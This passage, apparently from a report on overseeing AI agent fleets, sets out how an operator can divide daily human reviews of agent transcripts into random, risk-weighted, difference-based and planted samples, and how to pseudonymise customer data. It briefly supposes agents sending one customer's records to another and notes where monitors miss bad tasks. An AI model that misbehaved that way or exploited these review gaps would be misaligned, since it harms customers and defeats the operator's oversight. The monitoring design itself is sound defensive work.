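Reading transcripts at random raises a privacy problem because most of the customers whose conversations it exposes were dealing with agents that did nothing wrong. An operator that reads 250 random transcripts a day will read about 91,000 a year. Dubois and colleagues list filtering out personal information as a step in preparing transcripts, but this can also remove evidence of misbehaviour. If an agent emails one customer's records to another, blacking out both names could make the message look harmless. Replacing each name with a consistent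 label, such as "Customer 17", would protect the customers and still show that the records went to the wrong person. Reviewers with a specific reason could then ask for the original, and the operator would record who opened it.

Operators may be barred from using some transcripts, even to test a monitor. Boston and colleagues used invented documents because rules in regulated industries prohibit such experiments on clients' financial records. Operators can avoid the same restriction by building planted cases from invented customers.

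### Dividing 1,000 daily reviews

Suppose the operator of the example fleet can afford 1,000 reviews a day, which would take ten or eleven people at five minutes each. It has the monitor with 80% recall and suspects, correctly, that one task type contains most of the bad tasks. It could divide the reviews like this:

| Part | Reviews a day | How the operator chooses them | What they can establish |
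|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 250 | Any task in the fleet, with equal probability | An upper limit on the overall rate of bad tasks, and whether it is changing |
| Risk-weighted | 500 | All 42 alerts from the risky task type, plus 458 random unflagged tasks of that type | How many bad tasks this type contains, and how many the monitor misses |
| Difference-based | 150 | The ten most distinctive actions from each of 15 comparisons between groups | Whether one group does something new that needs investigating |
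| Planted | 100 | Invented cases of several kinds of misbehaviour | What share of each kind the reviewers catch |

On any one day, the random part has only a 2.5% chance of including a bad task. After 30 days, it will have covered 7,500 transcripts. If reviewers find nothing bad in them, the upper limit on the rate of bad tasks is 0.04%, or 200 a day. This would rule out a widespread problem, including one that nobody had thought to look for, but not a problem as small as the 50 bad tasks a day that the fleet actually has.

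The risk-weighted part finds most of the misbehaviour. Of the 42 tasks the monitor flags, 32 are bad, and it misses another eight among the 9,958 unflagged tasks of that type. Over 30 days, the 458 daily checks of unflagged tasks should find about 11 of the missed ones, enough to estimate roughly that the monitor misses eight a day. These checks also protect against a monitor that fails to detect the problem at all. If it had flagged none of the 40 bad tasks, the checks would still have an 84% chance of including at least one on the first day.

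The operator cannot estimate a rate of misbehaviour from the difference-based part, because they chose those actions for being unusual. Finding nothing on a given day is also weak evidence of good behaviour, particularly if all the groups misbehave in the same way. The difference-based part is useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour, which the operator can add to the monitor's instructions and the planted cases.

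The operator uses the planted cases to correct the other results for misbehaviour that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80 of the 100 planted cases, their recall is about 80%, give or take eight percentage points. The operator should then divide the random sample's upper limit by 0.8, which raises it from 0.04% to 0.05%. Each day's 100 cases include only 20 of each of five kinds, so one day's results for a single kind are very uncertain, but a month provides 600 of each.

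Reviewers should receive the random, risk-weighted and planted transcripts in one mixed queue, without knowing why the operator chose each one. They may look harder for a problem if they know that a transcript caused an alert, and may skim it if they know that it came from the random sample. Dubois and colleagues similarly recommend that people who check an automated scanner should not see its results.

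This division leaves about 498 alerts a day from other task types unread, including eight for bad tasks. Checking them all would require about five more reviewers. The operator could move some reviews from the risky type to these alerts once it has a good estimate of what the monitor misses in the risky type.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* gives auditors wide discretion over what to examine but recommends choosing a portion at random or by stratified sampling, so that trends remain meaningful. An operator should therefore keep all 250 random reviews even after confirming a bad task. Reviewers will then want to read the same agent's other transcripts, up to 250 a day for all five agents. They should take the time for this from the 458 unflagged checks, because cutting the random sample would make it harder to tell whether the rest of the fleet was getting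 worse.
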